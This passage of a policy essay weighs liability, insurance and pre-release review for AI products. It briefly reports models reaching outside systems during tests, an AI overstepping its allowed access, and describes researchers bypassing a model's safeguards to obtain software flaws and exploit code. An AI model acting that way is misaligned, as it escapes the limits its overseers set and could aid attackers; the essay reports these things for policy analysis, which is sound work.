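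### What spreads and what stays put

An editing mistake in a patient's blood cells can't be inherited, but a heritable edit can outlive the person who first carries it, although it doesn't necessarily become more common. Someone with one edited copy of a gene has a 50% chance of passing it to each child. If everyone in the family has two children, there will be about one carrier per generation on average, indefinitely.

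A gene drive is much harder to contain. It is a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it instead of half. Scientists hope to use gene drives to wipe out mosquitoes that carry malaria or make them harmless. Suppose a perfect drive does not weaken the animals that carry it, and that they mate at random. If it starts in a share *q* of the population's copies of a gene, its share after *t* generations is

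*1 − (1 − q)^(2^t)*

A drive that starts at 1% reaches 28% after five generations, 92% after eight and more than 99% after nine. Nine generations of mosquitoes take less than a year in a warm country. An ordinary edit with no effect on survival would stay at around 1%.

Genetic changes can sometimes be designed to be reversible. The mosquitoes that the biotechnology company Oxitec released in the Florida Keys in 2021 have a gene that kills their female offspring, so the modified population dies out unless the company keeps adding to it. Sherkow describes local opposition to gene drives in Key West, but these mosquitoes carry no drive. For human embryos, the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new ways of reversing an edit undermine the ban on heritable editing, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). Descendants could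 already use IVF and genetic tests to avoid passing an edit on. Either method would answer the objection that the change is permanent, but neither would help a child whom the edit had already made ill.

### Can anyone recall an AI model?

"How do you recall bytes when something goes wrong?" asks Javorsky. The answer depends on who has them. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can switch it off for everyone at once. OpenAI did this in 2025 with an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline by government order in June 2026.

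Nobody can do the same with published weights. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download a language model called LLaMA. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them but could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a more serious case. In December 2023, more than a year after its release, Stanford researchers reported that its training data contained links to over 1,000 images of child sexual abuse, and urged websites to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway, which had published the model, took down its copy in August 2024, but other copies stayed online. As Gans would expect, use revealed a problem, but too late for the model to be recalled.

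Published weights are still not quite like a gene drive, because they spread only when someone chooses to copy them, and most users move on to better models. How long an old copy stays dangerous depends on the harm. A model that finds flaws in software becomes less useful to criminals once people fix those flaws, but one that helps someone make a pathogen stays dangerous until people have a defence against it. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published an argument for putting more effort into such defences, on the grounds that stopping the spread of AI depends on a single chokepoint holding.

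Some effects of a hosted model may also remain after it is switched off. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI had had to correct the same model's flattery that spring. Users' skills can fade too. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics covered bowel examinations done without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of these examinations before the clinics introduced an AI assistant, and in 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

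Institutions can go back to old methods if they are willing to pay. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up chatbots, but Sweden has reversed a similar decision. After years of moving lessons onto screens, its government set aside 685 million kronor (about $65 million) in 2023 to buy printed textbooks. A ministry could also remove an AI tutor from lessons, though it could not remove it from pupils' phones.

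Most products therefore fall between the two cases in Gans's model, where either everyone can stop using the AI or nobody can. In his two-year example with a 40% chance of harm, releasing the AI to everyone is worth 0.34 units if all users can stop. That value falls by about 0.07 for each 10% of users who cannot stop, so release is better than a permanent ban only if at least 53% of users can. A regulator could estimate this share before release by asking schools or hospitals how they would manage without the product.

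A government that withdraws a hosted model may also push its users towards open models, which it cannot switch off. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), Tyler Cowen told Acemoglu that after "the yanking of Fable 5" everyone was obsessed with relying on more than one supplier. He added that many large American companies already used open models, very often Chinese ones.

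### Why restraint was easier in genetics

Geneticists gave up little by holding back in 1974. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another. Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. Berg and his co-signatories promised to stop their own work, whereas many who signed the 2023 letter did not work at the labs they wanted to pause.

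Heritable editing has also had few potential customers so far. Carroll explains that most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already use IVF and choose a healthy embryo. A couple would need editing only if every embryo would inherit the disease, as when both parents have sickle cell disease. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. A ban that affects few families is weak evidence that society could hold back a product that so many people want.

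The ban on heritable editing may soon be harder to maintain. A San Francisco company that wants to edit embryos has raised $30 million, according to UnHerd (2025). Mother Jones (2026) reports that some of the billionaires who financed the AI boom are now interested in embryo editing, partly because they hope cleverer people could keep AI under control. The technique is also improving. *Human Possibilities*, a blog, describes work by the biologist Dieter Egli, who edited human embryos with far less damage to their chromosomes than in earlier attempts. Egli said the method was nowhere near ready for a clinic.

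Restraint is possible even under strong commercial pressure. Companies have spent billions on gene therapies for living patients, yet they still wait for the FDA because the law forbids them to sell without its approval. Whether anyone can get around the rule matters more. The small number of frontier developers makes that harder, but perhaps only for months. Cowen mentioned a claim that open models are only nine months behind the best ones, and Acemoglu agreed that it is getting easier to distil a model (train a new one on its answers).

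Military rivalry makes AI even harder to control than gene editing. An edited baby takes twenty years to grow up and so gives an army no advantage, and China had no strategic reason to protect He Jiankui. Biological weapons are a better comparison. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran the largest programme in history.

The best reply is that geneticists had to build their norms too. No rules for such work existed when Berg postponed his experiment, but five years later NIH was enforcing some through its grants. Sherkow shows how other institutions added limits of their own. The Broad Institute, a research centre that holds important CRISPR patents, licenses them on condition that nobody uses them to edit human embryos, and review boards have stopped several CRISPR experiments over safety or ethical concerns. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely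 Than Dystopia* gives examples from other fields, such as geoengineering, where opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research. It adds that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, which suggests that AI norms would work better for models not yet built than for those already in use.

Australia went further and turned its norms into law. Since 2001 an independent regulator has decided who may work with modified organisms, and anything beyond low-risk work needs a licence. IDM's *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* proposes the same model for AI, and objects to an Australian plan to let developers judge whether their own systems are high risk. Copying the geneticists' informal methods would be harder. A geneticist who breaks the rules can lose grants, publications and access to a clinic, but an AI company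 pays for its own research and announces the results on its own website, so pressure would have to come from its computing suppliers, its customers or the courts.

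## Does the threat of paying for harm make firms careful

An AI developer that ignores scientists' disapproval may still fear a lawsuit. The case for releasing AI products first and dealing with harm afterwards depends on that fear making developers careful before release. American product liability law rests on this reasoning, as Lawfare explains, although for medicines and medical devices it works alongside government regulation.

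The law has two main ways to make a company pay for harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was.

### When courts work better than rules

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell made the standard comparison of liability with safety rules in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He argues that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

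An AI developer knows how it trained a model and what its tests found, and officials mostly don't. This favours liability, which lets the company choose the precautions that prevent the most harm for the money. But a ministry with exam results from every school may notice that students' writing is getting worse long before the maker of an AI tutor does. Liability, like a tax on actual harm, also does little to restrain an overoptimistic developer.

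Few people would sue over a decline in writing, and most who did would struggle to prove the cause. Courts normally ask whether the product more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 10% of pupils fail an exam without the AI tutor and 15% fail with it. The tutor then causes only one in three failures, so no pupil can show that it probably caused theirs. The company pays nothing, although it caused five failures per 100 pupils. If 25% failed with the tutor, every failing pupil could win, and the company would also pay for the ten failures per 100 pupils that would have happened anyway. Courts have occasionally used proportional liability instead, which in the first case would make the company pay each failing pupil a third of their loss.

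Liability is often cheaper to run than regulation because, as Shavell (2012) points out, courts examine a company's conduct only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator also checks companies that never hurt anyone. With thousands of AI products on sale, the savings could be large. But individual lawsuits are expensive, and by several estimates the American liability system costs at least a dollar to run for every dollar that reaches a victim.

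Shavell concludes that liability is appropriate for ordinary accidents and that society is right to regulate serious dangers to health and the environment. By the same reasoning, courts can deal with a chatbot that quotes a customer the wrong price, but they offer poor protection against an AI model that helps someone make a pathogen.

### What a company worth $1 billion will spend on safety

Suppose a developer is worth $1 billion and its AI model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 million. The table shows the company's spending on safety plus its expected payment for harm, in millions of dollars.

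| Spending on safety | Remaining chance of disaster | Total cost under full liability | Total cost if it can lose only $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 502 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 220 | 22 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 200 | 101 |
| 300 | 0.05% | 350 | 300.5 |

Under full liability, the company would spend $100 million on safety and cut the chance of disaster to 0.1%. With only $1 billion to lose, it would spend $2 million and leave the chance at 0.5%. Spending the next $18 million on safety would save society $300 million on average, but the company only $3 million.

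In this example, strict liability leads the company to take the right amount of care only if it has more than $80 billion to lose. Under negligence, $40 billion is enough if courts require the company to spend $100 million on care, because a company that meets the standard owes nothing.

The largest AI developers are worth more than either figure, so liability should influence them more than it influences a start-up. But they don't hold that value in cash, and a disaster would destroy much of it before the victims collected anything. Some harms, such as a severe pandemic, are also too large for any company to pay for, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion.

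### Why a legal minimum can make liability work better

Even a company that can pay in full may take too little care if it cannot guess what a court will demand. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, analysed this problem under negligence. In their model, the company minimises

*C(x) + A(x) × R(x)*

Here *x* is the level of care, *C* is its cost, *A* is the expected harm that remains, and *R* is the chance that a court will call that level of care inadequate.

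Given the safety measures in the table, a company rich enough to pay any damages will spend exactly $100 million if it knows that courts require that much, and it will owe nothing. If it has to guess, it might think there is a 50% chance that $20 million would satisfy a court and a 60% chance that $100 million would. Its expected total cost is then 20 + 0.5 × 200 = $120 million if it spends $20 million, and 100 + 0.4 × 100 = $140 million if it spends $100 million, so it chooses the lower level of care. Slight uncertainty can have the opposite effect, because a company that expects courts to demand roughly $100 million may spend a little extra to avoid liability.

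In a 1987 draft, Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that nobody could say how much care was enough. The same is true of frontier AI models, for which courts have few precedents.

A safety rule can help even if it requires less than the ideal amount of care. Suppose the government sets a minimum of $20 million, and the company concludes that courts will always require more than that. The chance that $20 million is inadequate rises from 50% to 100%, and the chance for $100 million rises from 40% to 80%. Spending $20 million now costs the company $220 million in total, while spending $100 million costs $180 million, so it raises its spending to $100 million, the ideal level.

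This depends on courts treating the rule as a minimum. If they accept compliance as a full defence, the company will spend $20 million and no more. A law that protects developers from lawsuits once they pass an official test could therefore make them less careful than they would be if they faced both the test and the threat of lawsuits.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) also recommends combining liability with regulation, but for different reasons. Regulators don't know enough to set the right rule for each company, and liability is weakened because some companies go bankrupt and some victims never sue. A minimum rule restrains companies with little to lose, while liability gives those that could do the most damage a reason to take more care than the rule requires.

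### How far existing law reaches

Defenders of assessing AI products after release point out that many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* argues that laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products cover most harms from AI, so governments should enforce them and gather evidence before writing new ones. The centre's model is commercial spaceflight, where Congress in 2004 temporarily barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating passenger safety unless a serious incident occurred. Companies still needed launch licences, had to warn passengers of the danger, and remained liable for damage.

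The comparison has limits because space tourists agree to the risk, while people harmed by someone else's use of AI do not. Congress has also repeatedly extended the ban, most recently to 2028, which shows that a temporary pause in regulation can last more than twenty years.

Recent cases show that existing law can reach AI companies. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. The crash happened in 2019, which shows that victims may wait years for a result. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. American copyright law sets minimum damages for each work, so the authors did not have to prove how much money they had lost.

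Lawsuits over what chatbots say are harder to win. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and treated the app as a product for some of the claims. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

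In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, and families and users filed seven more lawsuits against the company that November. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT. In *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, Tsalidis (July 2026) wrote that developers were still arguing that state product liability laws did not apply to them.

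The companies did become more careful. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raine lawsuit, and Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Bad publicity and pressure from politicians probably contributed too. The lawsuits involved identifiable victims and written records of the conversations, unlike a national decline in writing or trust.

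### Europe's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes some claims for compensation easier. It counts software as a product, including AI that runs on the seller's own computers, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must still show a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but they don't have to show negligence. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

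The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not a pupil's failure to learn to write or a worker's loss of a job. A company can usually escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may limit this defence. The defence could protect companies from paying for some of the harms that Gans and Howell expect people to discover only through use. De Boiscuillé (2026), in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, concludes that the reform brings AI under product liability law but only partly addresses the problems of proof.

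A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped people sue over other harms, such as discrimination. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022, but saw no prospect of agreement and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Why insurers are nervous

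Insurance could compensate victims when a company cannot pay. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude harm from AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Guerreiro and colleagues see the insurers' requests as a sign of how uncertain the risks are and how much people disagree about them.

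Insurers particularly fear many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million and almost never more than $140 million. If all the businesses use the same AI model, and it would fail for all of them or none, the average is still $100 million, but there is a 1% chance of a $10 billion bill.

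These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. A hospital without cover may demand stronger guarantees from the developer or decide not to use the product, so the exclusions could slow adoption without any new law. Some insurers, however, are starting to cover AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for AI tools that perform worse than expected.

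### When liability discourages useful products

Liability can also deter companies from useful work. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied what happened after jaw implants made by a small American company, Vitek, began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Patenting of implants fell by about 35% compared with other medical technologies.

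The suppliers' own patenting hardly changed, since implants were a tiny part of their business. If courts let victims sue the companies that supply chips or computing power to AI developers, a large supplier might similarly drop its smaller customers to avoid the risk. But the study counts patents, not injuries, so it cannot show how many of the missing implants would have been safe.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that American innovation flourishes where the law limits liability, citing Covid vaccines and SpaceX launches. But vaccine makers must first get the FDA's permission, and launch companies must first get a licence and usually insurance, so these examples give little support to having neither liability nor advance review. Galasso and Luo also found in an earlier study that medical device patenting fell when states limited the liability of doctors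 and hospitals, perhaps because these buyers became less interested in safer equipment.

Liability can lead companies to choose the better technology. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares two designs. Suppose design A is worth 2 units but does 1.2 units of harm, while the less developed design B is worth 1 unit and has a 30% chance of doing the same harm. Society gains 0.8 from A and an average of 0.64 from B. A ban on A would force everyone to use B. A tax on A's proven harm would also make companies choose B, because they would gain 0.8 from A and 1 from B. Under liability, they would also have to pay for any harm B did. Even if they could pay no more than the 1 unit B is worth, they would expect to gain only 0.7 from B, so they would choose A.

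In Gans's main model, liability always does at least as well as a tax, and a tax at least as well as a ban. This ranking assumes that governments tax only proven harm. A tax on expected harm could do just as well as liability. The ranking also assumes that the harm is moderate. The case for bans becomes stronger if the harm exceeds the benefits of even the most advanced version.

### Ways to repair liability

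A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove fault. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence, and that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller companies. The bill would address both problems, but strict liability alone cannot make a bankrupt company pay.

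Strict liability can also discourage safety measures. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, explains that developers give AI safety features goals such as "do not crash". Any crash then counts as a malfunction for which the developer is strictly liable, even if nobody could have prevented it. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", because a developer risks extra liability by adding a feature that prevents most accidents but not all.

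Compulsory insurance would help victims, and could make companies more careful if insurers inspected them. In the $1 billion example, an insurer that could see the safety measures would charge about $500 million to a company that spent $2 million on them, and $100 million to one that spent $100 million. The company would therefore spend the $100 million on safety. If the insurer could not see the measures, it would charge the same price regardless, and the company would have no reason to spend anything on them.

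Cover for $100 billion would also be hard to find, since insurers worldwide paid about $140 billion for all natural catastrophes in 2024. American nuclear law partly solves this problem. Each plant must buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all reactor operators contribute to a pool worth about $16 billion. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar plan in which frontier AI companies would share any catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. The companies would then have a reason to watch one another, but a careful company would need the power to inspect a careless rival or stop it from releasing a product.

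The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, cases in which an AI system does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. Suppose there are 200 near misses for every $100 billion disaster. If courts added $500 million in damages for each near miss, the developer would expect to pay for the full risk of disaster while it still has the money. But a court would have to estimate how likely the disaster was, and some disasters may come without warning. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual damages. In a case with $10 million of harm, $500 million in punitive damages would be 50 times the actual damages.

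A government could instead charge the developer in advance for expected harm. In the example, a company that spent $100 million on safety would owe another $100 million, which it could afford. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2011) recommends using liability as fully as possible and adding a tax only for harm that might not lead to a lawsuit. To set such a charge, the government would have to estimate the risk before release, which is much of the work liability was meant to avoid.

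For extreme risks, liability may not be enough even with these repairs. Chen and Hua's *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024) covers products such as self-driving cars, which can cause ordinary accidents and, more rarely, large-scale harm that no company could pay for. Making companies pay more than the actual damage for ordinary accidents can stop them from giving the AI too much autonomy, but it gives them little reason to do research that prevents only the extreme harm. In the version published in 2026, they conclude that regulation can do better at encouraging that research. Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar result when they limit a developer's liability to its sales revenue. Damages then no longer lead to the right decisions, but a compulsory trial with a cap on the number of users still does, because the cap works however little money the developer has.

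## Can governments run a pre-release review well

When liability fails to deter a harm, Shavell would use a regulator. In economists' models, the regulator is usually a planner who wants what is best for society. Real officials have careers to protect, small budgets and political superiors, and many economists doubt that they would review AI products well.

### Why economists distrust approving bodies

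Officials expect more blame for approving a harmful product than for delaying a good one, but the difference is smaller when people notice the delay. Daniel Carpenter found in 2002 that the FDA approved drugs faster if the disease they treated had wealthy patient groups and attracted press coverage. Hardly anyone campaigns for the release of an AI tutor they have never used, but if millions of pupils already use one, withdrawing it would quickly bring complaints. The same official may therefore be too strict before release and too slow to act afterwards.

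Regulators may also come to serve the companies they regulate, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A favourable rule can be worth a lot of money to a few companies, while each member of the public loses too little to complain.

AI regulators are especially at risk of depending on the companies they review, because those companies have most of the experts and computers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises the US government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research, and technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators. This may well improve the tests, but evaluators who need a company's goodwill to run them may hesitate to fail its next model. Charging companies a compulsory fee, whatever the result, would make evaluators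 less dependent on that goodwill.

Reviews also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $5 million review, roughly what the FDA charges for a new drug application, would take 0.1% of yearly revenue from a developer with $5 billion in sales and half from one with $10 million. Unclear requirements add to the cost. The economist Ariel Dora Stern found in 2017 that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk medical device waited about seven months longer than those that followed. Novelty explained little of the difference, and waits were shorter once the FDA had published objective guidance. An AI regulator could help small developers by publishing its tests and exempting less capable models.

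Finally, officials may use their discretion against political opponents. Veljko Fotak and colleagues studied American companies that asked for exemptions from President Trump's first-term tariffs on Chinese goods. Companies that had given money to Republican politicians were more likely to get an exemption, and those that had given to Democrats were less likely.

### Governments may intervene anyway

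A government can block an AI product after release even if no agency approves such products beforehand. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT under an existing privacy law, and the service returned four weeks later after OpenAI made changes. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. People in Italy also made more use of tools to bypass internet blocks.

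Supporters of review conclude that governments must either make rules in advance or improvise them in an emergency. A sceptic could answer that improvised measures end sooner. Italy's block lasted four weeks, while the American drug rules of 1962 are still in force.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main civilian body that tests AI models for the US government. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see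 what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. The agreements leave improvements voluntary and give CAISI no power to stop a release.

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. PBS (2026) reported that he told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Under the earlier draft, the government would have asked developers for 90 days of access to advanced models before release. Under the version he signed on 2 June, it asks for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

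The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* concerns only a model's ability to carry out or prevent cyberattacks. The National Security Agency decides, using classified tests, which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners". The public could wait longer than 30 days, since partners may get the model first. Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licences, permits or clearance before release.

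Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Newsday (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) questioned how voluntary the scheme would be, since officials might use their early access to win concessions from developers. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that a voluntary scheme cannot restrain a developer who refuses to take part. It argues that cybersecurity suits compulsory review because the tests are relatively objective, in that a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't.

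### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The scheme did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains.

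The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

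Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, because every other model it tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but it was right to make the comparison, because a bypass matters only if it lets people do harm that they couldn't do with models already on the market.

Anthropic says that before release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. Nobody found a way to unlock the model's hacking abilities in general, though Anthropic had warned that narrower bypasses were probably unavoidable. The government and the company had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before a model comes off the market.

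Without such a standard, officials may withdraw many harmless products. Suppose 5% of reported bypasses are dangerous, and officials with only a few days to decide recognise 90% of those but also mistake 20% of the harmless ones for dangerous. Only about 19% of their withdrawals would be justified. If a careful comparison with existing models reduced the share of harmless bypasses mistaken for dangerous from 20% to 2%, about 70% of withdrawals would be justified.

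Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score bypasses. The draft scores each bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. It released the model more widely in July. Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back online the next day. By then Anthropic had added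 a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Four weeks earlier, Trump's order had ruled out mandatory approval under the new scheme.

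The legal basis was also new. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three earlier opinions, it had said that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

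At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He insisted that it was based on a risk evaluation and said that CAISI makes such assessments for the department. Asked what would make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal", S&P Global (2026) reports. Developers have little real choice about a voluntary review if they can lose access to most of their market for skipping it.

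### What critics and supporters conclude

Tyler Cowen, who had earlier warned that a pause would help less careful countries, objected to the export controls of 12 June but not to the voluntary scheme. He wrote in The Free Press that the controls "could cripple AI progress" in the United States and elsewhere, and disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. The models were back within three weeks, so the direct damage was limited. But companies and allied governments had learned that they could lose an American model overnight, which gave them another reason to turn to non-American or open models.

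Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, blames the lack of rules. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, he imagines a country with a large drug industry and no FDA. A company releases a drug that helps millions but puts a few patients in hospital, and the government, which has no experience judging such trade-offs, bans it indefinitely. Ball thinks the same thing happened with Fable 5, and that frontier developers now in practice need the government's permission, whatever the order says.

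The FDA may reject a drug only for reasons set out in law. It must explain its decision in writing, and the company can appeal. Ball does not want an FDA for AI, but he wants Congress to put similar legal limits on whoever judges AI models. He argues that elected politicians are well placed to decide what is fair but not to judge how serious a bypass is, especially when they are short of time and dislike the company.

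That dislike had been public since at least February, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The June order may have been partly a punishment, as critics of official discretion would expect. But the government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, and it lifted the controls once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. The public evidence doesn't settle whether punishment was a motive, because Lutnick did not have to publish his reasons.

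Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is more doubtful about government intervention. It warns that regulatory capture could leave only a few models on the market, but agrees that any process should at least be predictable. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the company's founder, is on Amazon's board.

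Lutnick acted after release, so the episode was a post-market response, although both camps treat it as a lesson about approval. It is therefore a problem for the case for early release too. If officials withdraw products on weak evidence, early release becomes less valuable and companies have less reason to report problems they find. A country that relies on post-market responses needs clear rules for officials as much as one that tests first.

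### A promise of self-policing

No clear rules followed during the summer. On 9 September a coalition of about 30 groups, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework for the voluntary reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some details may need to stay secret, but warns that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

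On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

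Each company promised four layers of protection: controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors that oversees the other three layers. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord states that laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

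In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have held a first review by the board committee by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline and release a new model before an auditor had checked anything.

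### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI mainly by use. It prohibits a few uses, such as reading pupils' emotions at school, and requires an assessment before sale for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and marking pupils' work. An AI tutor would generally count as high-risk if it grades pupils or uses its grades to decide what they learn next, but probably not if it only answers questions.

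The assessment seldom involves official approval. For most high-risk uses, the company itself checks that its data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight meet the requirements, then signs a declaration. An outside body usually checks the AI only if it is part of a product that already needs an independent check, as many medical devices do. After the sale, the company must monitor how the product performs and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These include deaths, major damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights, but a slow decline in pupils' writing would not normally qualify. Authorities can order the product off the market.

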